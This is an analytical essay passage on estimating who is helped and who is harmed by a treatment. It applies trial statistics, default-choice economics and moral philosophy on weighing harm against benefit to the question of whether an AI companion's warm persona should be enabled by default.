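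Risk modelling predicts how likely each person is to have a bad outcome, then compares treated and untreated people within each band of risk. *Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses* applies this to a stroke trial, using four bands, and notes that under the PATH statement a good risk model built on outside data is preferable where one exists. The method works because the size of a benefit often depends on how much risk there is to remove. Suppose an AI companion prevents a quarter of depressive episodes but causes an episode in 2% of users. For people with a 40% risk, it removes 10 percentage points of risk and adds 2. For people with a 4% risk, it removes 1 point and adds 2. A single risk score would then separate those who should have the companion from those who shouldn't.

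Effect modelling instead estimates directly how each trait changes the effect of the treatment, so it can find differences in response that are unrelated to risk. For example, two equally lonely people might respond in opposite ways because one uses the chatbot to rehearse conversations and the other to avoid them. But the method requires estimating many more quantities, which makes it easy to mistake noise for a pattern. *Estimating individualized treatment effects from randomized controlled trials* therefore recommends penalties that shrink the estimated differences towards zero. For AI companions, risk modelling alone is unlikely to be enough, because lonely people could plausibly include both those who gain most and those who lose most.

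### Trying both settings on the same person

A crossover trial gives each person both settings in random order. This comes closer to observing the effect on an individual, but other things in the person's life can change between the two periods. If a user feels better in March with the persona than in April without it, the cause could be the persona or an argument with a friend in April.

Repeating the comparison helps to separate real differences between people from noise. If each person has the persona twice and goes without it twice, researchers can check whether the people who gained most the first time also gained most the second time. If they did, the differences between people are probably real. If the two results are unrelated, most of the apparent variation was noise. Doctors sometimes run a trial like this on a single patient, alternating a drug and a placebo over several periods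 to see which works better for that person.

Repeated crossover can also show that personal differences don't matter much. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) describe a study that gave each volunteer each of two formulations of a drug twice and measured how much of the drug reached the blood. The results gave no evidence that the difference between formulations varied from person to person. The average across all volunteers was a better guide to each volunteer than that volunteer's own results.

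Trials that switch a treatment on and off for the same person need effects that start quickly, fade quickly and stay the same over time. A painkiller's effect on pain and a chatbot's effect on mood after a conversation may meet those conditions, but an AI companion's effect on friendships probably doesn't. If someone stops seeing friends while using a companion, the friends may not return when it is switched off, and the trial would then wrongly count some of the damage against the period without it.

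Attachment can also distort the results. A person who has grown attached to a warm persona may be miserable in the weeks after losing it, which makes life with the persona look good by comparison. Researchers would then record dependence as a benefit. Waiting between periods lets short-lived distress pass, but it cannot restore the person to how they were before they started using the companion. To measure lasting effects, researchers need to compare different people, not different periods in the same person's life.

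### What antidepressants show about the spread of outcomes

Psychiatrists have argued for years about whether antidepressants help everyone a little or a few people a lot. Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan (2020) note in *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* that some patients seem to respond better than others, which encourages the belief that the drugs affect people differently. But patients on placebo also improve by different amounts, so the researchers compared how widely outcomes varied in the drug and placebo groups.

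A drug that helps some people and harms others should usually make outcomes more spread out than they are on placebo, while a drug that adds the same amount to everyone's improvement leaves the spread unchanged. Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller (2020), in *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression*, pooled 169 trials with 58,687 patients. The drugs' average advantage over placebo was about 2 points on a standard depression scale, and the spread of outcomes was nearly the same in both groups. The trials therefore gave little sign that individual effects differed much.

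A ratio near 1 is weaker evidence that users respond alike than it seems. In the 1,000-user example, the persona's effects (+2 units for 900 people, −10 for 100) have a standard deviation of 3.6 units. Suppose users' welfare without the persona has a standard deviation of 10 units and is unrelated to the effect. The standard deviation with the persona would then be about 10.6, a ratio of only 1.06. *Understanding variability*, a guide to this kind of analysis, treats a ratio of 1.2 as a small difference. If the 100 would otherwise have been 6 units better off on average than the 900, the ratio would be exactly 1 despite the opposite effects.

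The result can reverse when researchers change their assumptions. *Understanding variability* describes an analysis in which patients on antipsychotic drugs varied less than patients on placebo. The team later re-analysed the same 17,202 people and found that those on the drugs varied more. The team had first assumed that people who respond well to placebo also tend to benefit more from the drug, but the data suggested that they tend to benefit less.

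The shape of the distribution of outcomes can reveal more than its width. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds individual records from 232 placebo-controlled antidepressant trials with 73,388 participants. Three overlapping bell curves fit the participants' improvements better than one.

| Type of response | Average improvement | Share on drug | Share on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 16.0 points | 24.5% | 9.6% |
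| Non-specific | 8.9 points | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Minimal | 1.7 points | 12.2% | 21.5% |

On this account, the average advantage of 1.75 points comes mostly from about 15% of patients who improve a great deal because of the drug. This is consistent with the studies of spread, because the three curves imply a standard deviation of about 7.4 points on the drug and 7.3 on placebo, a ratio of 1.02. Studies that compare spread can therefore easily miss an effect concentrated in a minority of patients.

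But these three groups describe how patients fared, not how the drug affected each of them, and all three also appear on placebo. The 15% is the share of patients the drug helped minus the share it harmed. If being well means improving greatly, the share harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 9.6%. Those patients would have improved greatly on placebo but not on the drug, and the share helped would exceed 15% by the same amount.

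*Use of Quantile Treatment Effects Analysis to Describe Antidepressant Response* compared the same trials rank by rank, among patients who began with severe depression. At every rank, from the worst responders up, patients on the drug did at least as well as patients on placebo. But the patients at a given rank in the two groups are different people, so concluding that the drug harmed nobody requires assuming that each patient would hold roughly the same rank with or without it. When the researchers measured improvement in percentages, they found no sign that this assumption failed, but they did find signs when they measured it in points.

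### Should unobservable effects guide the decision?

Some statisticians think the fraction harmed should not affect decisions. The dispute began with an example from Mueller and Pearl. In a randomised trial, 49% of patients survive a deadly disease with a new drug and 21% survive without it, with the same results for men and women. Once the drug is on sale, 70% of each sex choose to take it. Among men, 70% survive whether they take it or not. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who don't.

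Together with the trial results, these choices show how many men the drug saves and how many it kills, which the trial alone could not. The men who avoid the drug and survive make up 21% of all men (70% of 30%). The trial showed that 21% of men would survive if nobody took the drug, so none of the men who choose it would survive without it. Similarly, the men who take the drug and survive make up 49% of all men, which is everyone who would survive if all men took it. So the men who avoid it would all die if they took it. The drug therefore saves 49% of men and kills 21%. The same reasoning for women gives 28% saved and none killed. Mueller and Pearl conclude that only men have reason to hesitate.

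Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". If a doctor knows nothing else about a male patient, giving him the drug raises his chance of survival from 21% to 49%. Under a rule requiring the chance of benefit to be at least three times the chance of harm, men would not get the drug, and 28 more out of every 100 would die. The calculation also relies on people in the trial being like people in the market, and on each person's response being stable over time. Dawid and Senn consider both assumptions implausible.

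In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (2023), Sarvet and Stensrud trace the disagreement to two meanings of harm. A treatment harms a patient in the counterfactual sense if the patient would have done better without it. It harms a patient in the interventionist sense if people with the same known traits do worse on average with it. A doctor who prescribes one of two equally good treatments may harm some patients in the counterfactual sense while giving proper care. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), they argue that the two approaches always lead to the same conclusion about whether a treatment is harmful if both use all the available information.

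In the example, that information is what each man would choose. If the doctor gives the drug only to men who want it, 70% of men survive. Neither side would object to this. Mueller and Pearl argue for finding a marker that separates the two kinds of men, and Dawid and Senn say it is better to observe such a trait in the patient than to infer how common it is. So even someone who would never base a treatment decision on the fraction harmed can use it to judge how much there is to gain from looking for a marker.

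The disagreement is about cases where no marker is available. Sarvet and Stensrud show that averages are enough to decide if preventing a death from the drug counts the same as preventing a death from the disease. If causing a death is worse than letting the disease cause one, the decision depends on a number that no trial can measure exactly and on a moral judgment about how much worse it is.

However, the fraction harmed need not be known exactly. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, show that the three-to-one rule permits treatment whenever that fraction is below half the average effect, here 14%. The trial alone allows anything from 0 to 21%, so it doesn't settle whether to treat. Dawid and Senn devised another example to show that the fraction remains uncertain, but its upper limit there is 12%, which is low enough to justify treatment.

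Watson and Beckers can settle more cases by assuming that the treatment never lowers anyone's chance of recovery. A designer who suspects that a persona helps some users and harms others cannot make this assumption, because it rules out the harm in advance.

### A trial that could detect a split

An AI developer could test a warm persona by randomly assigning consenting new users to a warm or a neutral version for six months. Users couldn't switch versions, since that would make the two groups harder to compare, but anyone could leave the trial. The developer would keep surveying those who left, because they might be the people the persona had harmed. An independent board would watch for serious harm and could stop the trial.

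Before the assignment, all participants would answer questions about loneliness, depression, friendships, age and past use of companions. They would also say which version they would choose. A third group would then choose their own version, which would show whether people's stated preferences match their real choices and whether they choose what is good for them. Researchers would measure the main outcomes, mental health and time with other people, using surveys outside the chatbot. They would decide in advance what score counts as being well.

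They would then use half of the participants to build a model that predicts who gains and who loses, and test it on the other half, so that patterns found only in the first half don't count as evidence. They would apply the Gail and Simon test to the second half to check whether the people predicted to lose do lose while the others gain. The bounds would give a range for the fraction harmed, including people the model fails to identify. They could study mood after each conversation separately in a small repeated crossover, where lasting effects matter less.

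The size of the trial depends mainly on how well the questions identify the users who lose. Suppose again that 10% of users lose 10 units, the rest gain 2, and welfare scores have a standard deviation of 10. If the model identified the users who lose perfectly, about 700 people in the test half would give an 80% chance of detecting that the two groups respond in opposite ways. If it flagged the same number of users but only 30% of them actually lost, the flagged group would lose 1.6 units on average, and the test half would need nearly 10,000 people for the same chance.

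If the feature actually harms fewer than one in six of the flagged users, the flagged group gains on average, and the test will not detect a split however many people take part. The developer would then do better to spend money on more informative questions than on more participants.

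## Which default does the most good when users are split?

Even if a trial showed that a warm persona helps 900 users and harms 100, the designer would still have to pick the setting that all 1,000 start on. The best choice depends on which users would change it and how hard it would be for them to do so. Economists have developed a theory of this problem, mostly for workplace pensions, where employees with different needs also share one default.

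### What happened when a firm stopped requiring a choice

The main evidence for active choice comes from Carroll and colleagues' study of a firm that switched from a 30-day form to a telephone line in November 1997. The firm switched for convenience and did not expect the change to affect how many people joined the pension plan. Of the employees hired between January and July 1997, when the firm used the form, 69% had joined after three months, compared with 41% of those hired in the same months of 1998. The gap shrank to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half.

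The deadline doesn't seem to have made employees' decisions careless. After allowing for pay, age, sex and marital status, the savings rates people chose under the deadline varied slightly less than those the later group had reached after thirty months. The researchers point out that this could also mean people relied less on what they knew about their own circumstances.

A two-year delay costs an employee some savings, which they can partly make up later. The same delay could hurt a user of a warm persona much more if the harm builds up, so getting people onto the right setting early may matter more for a chatbot than for a pension.

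### When active choice beats a default

Carroll and colleagues built a model to find out when a firm should require employees to choose a savings rate. Each employee has an ideal rate, which the firm doesn't know, and every period at a different rate causes a loss that grows with the square of the distance from the ideal. The effort of changing rates varies randomly from period to period, and employees with present bias wait too long for a period when it's low.

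If employees have similar needs and procrastinate little, the best default is in the middle of the range of ideal rates. If their needs differ widely and they procrastinate only mildly, the best default is near one end of the range, because people far from it switch at once and people close to it lose little by waiting. If their needs differ widely and they procrastinate a lot, active choice is best. When procrastination is severe enough, active choice is best even if needs differ only slightly.

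In the model, employees know what is good for them. Carroll and colleagues think this is roughly true of savings rates but not of investments, where many people know little and treat the default as advice. They therefore favour a default for investments and active choice for savings rates. A firm can combine the two by making employees pick a rate and investing the money in a standard fund unless they choose another.

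New users of a companion are probably closer to the investment case, since someone who has never talked to a warm chatbot every night for six months has little basis for predicting how it will affect them. But this favours a default only if the company knows more than the user and wants what is good for the user. Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2022) found in laboratory experiments that defaults carry more information when the people who set them and the people who face them have similar interests. They also found that people follow a default more readily than equally informative advice. A company that earns more when people talk for longer could therefore mislead more users with a default than with a recommendation.

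### Why a worse default can leave people better off

People who procrastinate sometimes do better with a default that suits them badly, because it gives them a reason to act. *Passive Decisions and Potent Defaults* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2003) shows this with a simplified model. In each pay period, changing the savings rate takes 1 unit of effort with probability μ and none otherwise. Employees lose L units per period until they change the rate.

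An employee who waits for a free moment loses an average total of μL/(1 − μ), while one who acts at once loses μ on average. Acting at once is therefore better when L is above 1 − μ. But employees with present bias multiply all future losses by a number β below 1, so they act at once only when L reaches 1/β − μ. When L is between these two values, they keep waiting even though they would be better off acting.

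The researchers set μ at 0.9 and β at two-thirds, so harmful waiting occurs when the loss per period is between 0.1 and 0.6 units. An employee who loses 0.5 units per period keeps waiting and loses an average of 4.5 units in total, while one who loses 0.6 per period acts at once and loses only 0.9.

Choi and colleagues calculated the best default for four real companies and got answers from 0% to 15% of pay. Small differences in the data could change the answer greatly. At a financial company, the best default was 2% when calculated from the savings of employees with three to five years of service and 14% when calculated from those with five to seven years, although the two groups saved in nearly the same way. A firm would need to know its employees' needs very precisely to rely on such a calculation.

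The model's recommendation is more stable when the wrong setting is very bad for users. Everyone for whom the default is wrong then switches at once, so the best default is the setting that is ideal for the most users, since fewer people then have to make the effort to switch. In the 1,000-user example, the persona would start on.

A deliberately bad default is harder to apply to a feature that is either on or off. A chatbot could refuse to reply until the user picks a tone, but that would be active choice. Starting with the persona off might push some of the 900 to turn it on, but they would gain only 2 units each.

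### How much of the cost of leaving is real?

People often keep a default when another option seems clearly better for them, as if leaving it were expensive. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, call this apparent expense the as-if cost and write it as γ. If u is the value a person gets from an option, they leave the default when:

u(preferred option) − u(default) > γ

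This rule describes what people do. To judge how well off they are, Goldin and Reck subtract only the part of γ that people really bear, which is a share π between 0 and 1:

- Welfare of someone who leaves the default = u(preferred option) − πγ
- Welfare of someone who stays = u(default)

The share π depends on why people stay with the default. If leaving takes hours of tedious work and people judge this correctly, π is 1. If they never notice the setting, π is 0, because switching would take almost no effort. If they stay because of present bias, π equals β in the simplest version of the model.

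Suppose an employee would gain $300 from a different plan but stays put because γ is $500. Forcing them to choose changes their welfare by $300 − $500π, so they gain $300 if none of the cost is real and lose $200 if all of it is. The same reasoning applies to everyone who stays with a default, since none of them could gain more than γ by switching. Forcing a choice is the best policy if π is 0 for everyone, because it can't make any of them worse off, and the worst if π is 1, because it can't make any of them better off. When π is high, the best policy is often the default that the fewest people leave, a rule of thumb that Thaler and Sunstein proposed in 2003.

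People's choices reveal γ but not π. At the pension plan that Goldin and Reck studied, the average as-if cost was $2,028 for an employee with the median salary of $40,000. Active choice was best if the real share of that cost was below about 8%, or $162. That employee earned about $19 an hour, so choosing would have to take more than eight hours to cost $162. Filling in the forms usually takes less than an hour. Comparing the options takes longer, but Goldin and Reck think the real cost is probably still below the threshold.

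Evidence about why people stay with a default can narrow the range for π. Blumenstock and colleagues' experiment in Afghanistan pointed to both present bias and the mental effort of comparing plans, which would put π between 0 and 1. Inattention would push it lower. Goldin and Reck cite studies of health insurance in which the as-if cost of switching fell from thousands of dollars to hundreds once researchers accounted for inattention. But Carroll and colleagues found little sign that forgetting was the problem in pensions. Among employees who answered a survey about a plan they had not joined, 3.3% joined in the next four months, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't answer. Only 123 people answered, so the 3.3% represents about four people.

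### Does the uncertainty matter in practice?

Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, estimated the best pension default under several explanations of why people stick with defaults and found, more reassuringly, that it changed little. Goldin and Reck confirm this for defaults between 0% and 15% of pay. Whatever the value of π, the best default was 6%, which was the highest rate the employer matched and the default that the fewest employees opted out of.

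The two papers differ mainly over which policies to compare. Bernheim and colleagues set aside extreme defaults because such defaults would break legal limits on contributions. Goldin and Reck point out that an employer can instead require employees to choose as a condition of employment. Once they include this policy, the answer depends on π. They note that some of the earlier paper's calculations are roughly equivalent to setting π at 1%, which would favour active choice.

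However, active choice was the riskier policy. With a 6% default, employees fell short of the ideal by 0.4% to 0.5% of annual pay, whatever the value of π. With active choice, the shortfall could be from zero to 4.4%, depending on π. If every value of π is equally likely, the average shortfall is 2.3% with active choice and 0.4% with the default, although Goldin and Reck think active choice is probably the better policy.

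A later paper, *Optimal Default Options* (Bernheim and Mueller Gastell, 2020), looked at choices with only a few options and studied what happens as the cost of leaving a default becomes small. On a continuous scale, such as a savings rate, the default that the fewest people leave is approximately best unless people exaggerate the cost of leaving more than threefold, provided that their ideal rates are unrelated to their costs and biases. The threshold is threefold because, among people who keep the default and judge the cost correctly, the average loss from a slightly wrong setting is a third of the cost they avoid. If they exaggerate the cost threefold, the average loss equals the cost they avoid.

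This threshold disappears when there are a few distinct options. When opting out is easy, almost everyone who keeps a default wants it, so the designer should minimise opt-outs even if people are badly biased. The designer should give more weight to opt-outs that burden people more.

This seems to justify turning on a persona by default when 900 of 1,000 users would want it on, but the result assumes that switching away from the default is easy for everyone and that everyone sees it as easy. In the Google experiment, about a third of users were persistently inattentive and behaved as if switching were impossible. The result also assumes that the designer accepts users' own view of which setting is best. When the designer thinks people should save more than they would choose to, for example, Bernheim and Mueller Gastell find that the best default savings rate can be higher than the most popular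 one.

### The persona in the standard model

Goldin and Reck's two rules give an exact answer for the 1,000 users if they all have the same as-if cost and know how the persona affects them. With the persona on, the 900 would each gain 2 units and the 100 would each lose 10.

| As-if cost (γ) | On by default | Off by default | Active choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1,800 − 100π | 1,800 − 900π | 1,800 − 1,000π |
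| 5 units | 1,800 − 500π | 0 | 1,800 − 5,000π |
| 20 units | 800 | 0 | 1,800 − 20,000π |

If leaving the default seems to impose a burden of 1 unit, everyone ends up with the right setting, and the options differ only in how many users bear that burden. At 5 units, the harmed users still turn the persona off to avoid losing 10, but the others don't turn it on because they would gain only 2. At 20 units, nobody switches, and active choice does best only if less than 5% of the burden is real.

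In this table, starting with the persona on is never worse than starting with it off, because harmed users have five times as much to gain from changing the setting as the others do. Making the harm worse can even increase total welfare. If γ is 20 and the 100 harmed users would lose 30 units each instead of 10, they would now turn the persona off. The total would change from 800 to 1,800 − 2,000π, which is an increase as long as less than half of the cost is real.

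Relying on this argument when designing a companion would be reckless, because it holds only if people notice that the persona is harming them, blame the persona and not something else, and remain able to act.

### When the harm affects the choice

Goldin and Reck extend their model to people who make mistakes even when they choose actively, by adding a term for effects on welfare that people ignore when choosing. For example, the 100 harmed users might gain 3 units of enjoyment from the persona but lose 13 units in sleep and friendships without connecting the loss to it. They are still 10 units worse off, but they now want the persona more than the users it helps do.

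If γ is 2.5 units, opt-in sorts users in the worst possible way. The 900 leave the persona off because they would gain only 2 units each, while the 100 turn it on because they expect to gain 3. The total is −1,000 before counting the effort of switching. On by default yields 800. Active choice also puts everyone on the persona, so it yields 800 minus the real cost of choosing.

No single default can separate the two groups in this case, because users' choices don't help identify who benefits. The designer can either decide whether the persona is worth offering to everyone or find another way to tell users apart, such as setting each person's default based on what the company knows about them.

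In the pension data, active choice could not be the best policy if employees made even the fairly small mistake of choosing to save about 7% less than was good for them. This held even when leaving the default was no real trouble. Active choice works well for people who exaggerate the trouble of leaving a default but choose sensibly when required to.

Goldin and Reck assume that a default doesn't change what people want, but a warm persona might, because users can become attached to it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, some people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Leaving could also become harder over time. If turning the persona off feels like a loss of 3 units in the first week and 15 units after six months, a user whom the persona harms by 10 units would turn it off in the first week but not after six months. A user who puts off leaving may therefore lose the will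 to do so, whereas a pension saver who puts off a decision can usually still make it the next year.

It is hard to decide when to ask users whether they want the persona. New users aren't yet attached to it, but they don't know how it will affect them. After six months they know more, but those it has harmed may no longer want to give it up.

### The example with switching rates

Real users are unlikely to behave as uniformly as those in the model. Only some of the users the persona harms will switch it off, and some of the people it would help will never try it. The table below uses invented rates. It subtracts 0.1 units per user for making an active choice and ignores the effort of changing a default.

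| Arrangement | Helped users with persona on | Harmed users with persona on | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | 855 (95%) | 80 (80%) | +910 |
| Active choice | 720 (80%) | 50 (50%) | +840 |
| Opt-in | 270 (30%) | 10 (10%) | +440 |
| Opt-in, if the persona attracts harmed users | 270 (30%) | 60 (60%) | −60 |

Having the persona on by default does the most good, mostly because the persona helps so many people. Letting users turn it off adds only 110 units compared with keeping it on for everyone. Twenty harmed users avoid 200 units of harm by turning it off, but 45 users it was helping also turn it off and lose 90 units of benefit.

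Opt-in protects 70 more users from harm than on by default would, a gain of 700 units. But it also leaves 585 more people without the benefit, a loss of 1,170 units. Opt-in would do more good only if more than 56% of the people the persona helps turned it on, instead of 30%.

Active choice comes closer to matching on by default. It protects another 30 harmed users, a gain of 300 units, and deprives 135 people of a benefit, a loss of 270. It would be 30 units ahead if choosing took no effort, but the effort takes away 100 units and puts it behind. The ranking could therefore change if the question took only a second to answer, or if it helped people choose better. If 42 or fewer of the 100 harmed users chose the persona, instead of 50, active choice would do better than on by default even with the effort included.

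The last row shows that opt-in isn't always the cautious choice. If the persona mostly attracts the people it harms, opt-in does worse than not offering it at all. With 30% of the helped users joining, this happens once more than 54 of the 100 harmed users join. We would need evidence on who opts in to real companions to know whether they attract people this way.

The ranking also depends on counting harm and benefit equally. Turning the feature on by default leaves 80 people worse off, eight times as many as ordinary opt-in does, so a designer who gives more weight to harm could reasonably prefer opt-in.

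### Choosing without knowing the rates

Before launch, a designer usually does not know how many people would switch. The designer can assign a probability to each possibility and pick the arrangement with the best average result. If there is no good basis for probabilities, the designer can use minimax regret, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. An arrangement's regret is how much worse it does than the best arrangement would have done in the same circumstances. The designer works out the largest regret each arrangement could produce, then picks the arrangement with the smallest.

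Suppose the designer thinks there are three possibilities. In the baseline case, users behave as in the first three rows of the table above. In the attraction case, harmed users want the persona, so 95% keep it when it is on by default, 60% opt in when it is off, and 90% select it under active choice. In the inattention case, harmed users never look at their settings, so all of them keep the persona when it is on by default and none opt in when it is off. Under active choice, however, they recognise the risk and only 10% select it. The users whom the persona helps behave the same way in all three cases.

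| Arrangement | Baseline | Attraction | Inattention | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | +910 | +760 | +710 | 530 |
| Active choice | +840 | +440 | +1,240 | 320 |
| Opt-in | +440 | −60 | +540 | 820 |
| Off for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,240 |

Turning the persona on by default is best in two of the three cases, but active choice is best by minimax regret. If harmed users are merely inattentive, turning it on by default falls 530 units short of the best arrangement, because those users are never asked to choose. Active choice never falls more than 320 units short. Opt-in does badly because few of the people who would benefit turn the persona on.

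For the pension plan, minimax regret gives the opposite answer. It favours the 6% default, even though Goldin and Reck think active choice is more likely to be best. If none of the as-if cost is real, the default is worse than active choice by about 0.4% of annual pay, or $160 for the median employee. If all of it is real, active choice is worse by about 3.9%, or $1,560. The answer differs for the persona because that example assumes choosing a tone is easy, with a burden of 0.1 units per user. If the burden were more than about 0.2 units, minimax regret would favour on by default there too.

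The rule doesn't require probabilities, but its result depends heavily on which possibilities the designer includes. Without the inattention case, an on-by-default setting would have no regret. The designer could test whether that case belongs on the list by asking a small group of users which tone they want and comparing their answers with the settings other users end up with when nobody asks. The designer would also need to know which of those users the persona harms.

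## How much more should serious harm count than benefit?

In the totals so far for the warm persona, a unit of harm counts the same as a unit of benefit. A harm weight is the number by which a designer multiplies harm before comparing it with benefit. With a weight of 3, preventing one unit of harm is worth giving up three units of benefit. The units already reflect how serious a harm is, since each harmed user loses 10 and each helped user gains 2, so seriousness alone doesn't justify a weight above 1. Moral philosophers have proposed several other reasons for one.

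### What the weight changes

Given the switching rates from the previous section, each arrangement's total depends on the harm weight, w, which applies to the 10-unit losses but not to the small effort of making a choice.

| Arrangement | Total welfare | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | 1,710 − 800w | below 1.23 |
| Active choice | 1,340 − 500w | 1.23 to 2 |
| Opt-in | 540 − 100w | 2 to 5.4 |
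| Off for everyone | 0 | above 5.4 |

On by default provides the most benefit, but its total falls fastest as the weight rises because it leaves 80 harmed users with the persona. It ties with active choice at a weight of about 1.23, where 1,710 − 800w equals 1,340 − 500w.

Opt-in does well at higher weights only because it keeps out most of the users the persona would harm. If 60% of them join instead of 10%, opt-in's total is 540 − 600w, which is below active choice's total at every weight. Active choice is then the best option up to a weight of about 2.7, above which the designer should remove the persona. So a designer who gives harm triple weight should choose opt-in if few of these users would join, and remove the persona if most would.

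Active choice also depends on harmed users declining the persona when asked. In the attraction case from the previous section, 90% of harmed users select it and 95% keep it if it starts on, so active choice is never the best option. Leaving the persona on is best if the weight on harm is below 1.8. Above that, removing it is better.

### Adding up gains and losses equally

Utilitarians aim for the greatest sum of benefits, whoever receives them. Their harm weight is 1, so they would turn the persona on by default.

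The usual objection to adding up benefits and harms is that enough small benefits can justify any harm to one person. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes a well-known example by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Equipment has fallen on a man in a television station's transmitter room, and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match will end in an hour, and his injury won't get worse if the rescuers wait. If enough people are watching, adding up the benefits and harms favours leaving him there until the match ends.

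Some people accept that conclusion, and Bertram doubts that Scanlon's answer reflects common moral conviction. A better reply is that refusing to add up harms across people can also lead to terrible results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism describes a choice between one person suffering agony for a hundred years and a million people suffering it for one day less. The one person has a slightly stronger complaint than any of the million, but it is hard to believe that this is enough reason to spare the one instead of the million.

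### Giving priority to the worse off

In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) describes the Priority View, which still adds up benefits but gives each one more weight the worse off its recipient is. The weight depends on how well off that person is in absolute terms, not compared with others. Parfit's analogy is that people at high altitudes would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down.

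Parfit says we must use our judgement to decide how much more such benefits matter on this view. To illustrate how the view could produce a harm weight, suppose a unit of welfare counts in inverse proportion to a person's welfare level, so that it counts twice as much at level 10 as at level 20. If all 1,000 users start at level 100, a unit lost counts on average only 1.06 times as much as a unit gained, and the persona should be on by default. If they start at level 20, the weight is 1.45, which favours active choice. At level 12, the weight is 2.3, which favours opt-in if few of the users the persona would harm turn it on.

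The two groups may also start at different levels. If the harmed users start at 12 and the others at 20, the weight on harm rises to 3.8. If the persona instead helps lonely people who start at 12 and harms people who start at 20, the weight falls to 0.9, so harm counts slightly less than benefit. Giving priority to people who are worse off can therefore be a reason to offer a companion more freely.

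In a 2018 chapter summarised on PhilArchive, Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argue that egalitarian views better respect both the unity of the individual and the separateness of persons. Unity matters because a person can sensibly risk a loss for a chance of a gain to themselves. A user with a 90% chance of gaining 2 units and a 10% chance of losing 10 has an expected gain of 0.8 units. Under the formula above, a user at level 12 should not take this gamble, even if nobody else is affected.

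One reply is that people may take risks for themselves that a company shouldn't take for them. The persona also differs from a gamble one person takes, because across 1,000 users it will harm about 100 people while others benefit.

### Comparing individual complaints

Scanlon rejects any adding up of different people's losses in cases like Jones's. His theory, contractualism, holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit explains in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism* that people may object to a principle only because of its effects on themselves or on any one other person. So each viewer can object to missing fifteen minutes of football, but nobody can object to the viewers' combined loss.

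For the persona, this means comparing one harmed user's loss of 10 units with one helped user's loss of 2. The harmed user has the stronger complaint, however many others would benefit. No fixed harm weight can reproduce that result for every number of people helped. If the persona helped 9,000 people instead of 900, opt-in would beat removal at any weight below 54, but the comparison between individuals would be the same.

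Scanlon makes two exceptions. The number of people affected can break a tie between equal burdens, and it can also count when one burden is not much smaller than another. A loss of 2 units is probably too small to count against a loss of 10, but his theory has no exact cut-off. Some philosophers defend a similar middle position, on which many lost limbs can outweigh a death but no number of headaches can.

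Scanlon thinks utilitarians go wrong by counting how many people benefit, but Parfit thinks their mistake is ignoring how benefits are distributed. Parfit imagines that Jack and a million others will die at 30 unless doctors intervene. The doctors can either let Jack alone live to 70 or let everyone, including Jack, live to 35. Comparing individual complaints favours Jack, because he would lose 35 years under the second option, while each of the others would lose only 5 under the first. Parfit calls this conclusion clearly false, and recommends that Scanlon stop considering only individual complaints and give more weight to the worse off.

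Some contractualists accept the result about Jack because they think the restriction keeps their theory from making utilitarianism's extreme demands. Scanlon was less confident. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quotes his later remark that he had been "under no illusion" that he had solved the problem.

Contractualists also disagree about when to compare complaints. Before launch, if nobody can tell who is at risk, each user can expect to gain 0.8 units and has no reason to object. After launch, 100 people have each lost 10 units. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that judging by people's prospects beforehand fits many intuitions about public health, though perhaps not all. Rüger argues for judging by outcomes, with some amendments.

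Judging by prospects rewards ignorance, so it is a poor guide for a company that could easily find out more. If a questionnaire flagged a group in which 30% of people would be harmed, members of that group could expect to lose 1.6 units each, and they would have a complaint. The company could avoid such complaints by never asking the questions.

### Is causing harm worse than withholding a benefit?

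Another reason for a harm weight above 1 is that the duty not to injure people may be stronger than the duty to help them. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, compares the driver of a runaway tram, who can steer towards one man instead of five, with a judge who can have an innocent man executed to prevent a riot that would kill five people. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one but the judge must not order the execution. Foot argues that the driver will injure someone either way and should injure as few as possible, whereas the judge would be injuring one person to help others.

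James Rachels challenged the distinction between killing and letting die in 1975 with two men who each want a young cousin dead. One drowns the boy in the bath. The other finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels thinks they behave equally badly, and concludes that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Warren Quinn replied that causing harm takes a stronger justification than allowing it, but that two acts with no justification can be equally bad.

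Another challenge from psychology is that the supposed difference between harming and not helping might just reflect a stronger dislike of losses than of missed gains. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600. When they described the certain option as saving 200 people, 72% chose it. When they described the same option as letting 400 die, 22% did. Frances Kamm replies with the case of a driver who is taking five people to get antivenom and can arrive in time only by running over someone in the road. All six stand to lose their lives, yet it still seems wrong to run the person over.

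The persona falls between two of Foot's other examples. She thinks it is acceptable to raise a country's level of education even if we can predict from statistics that more people will kill themselves as a result. But she regards merchants who knowingly sell poisonous cooking oil as murderers, although they don't want anyone to die. A company is closer to the first case if it only suspects that the persona will harm some users, and closer to the second if it has run a trial, knows which users are likely to be hurt, and leaves the persona on for them because doing so is profitable.

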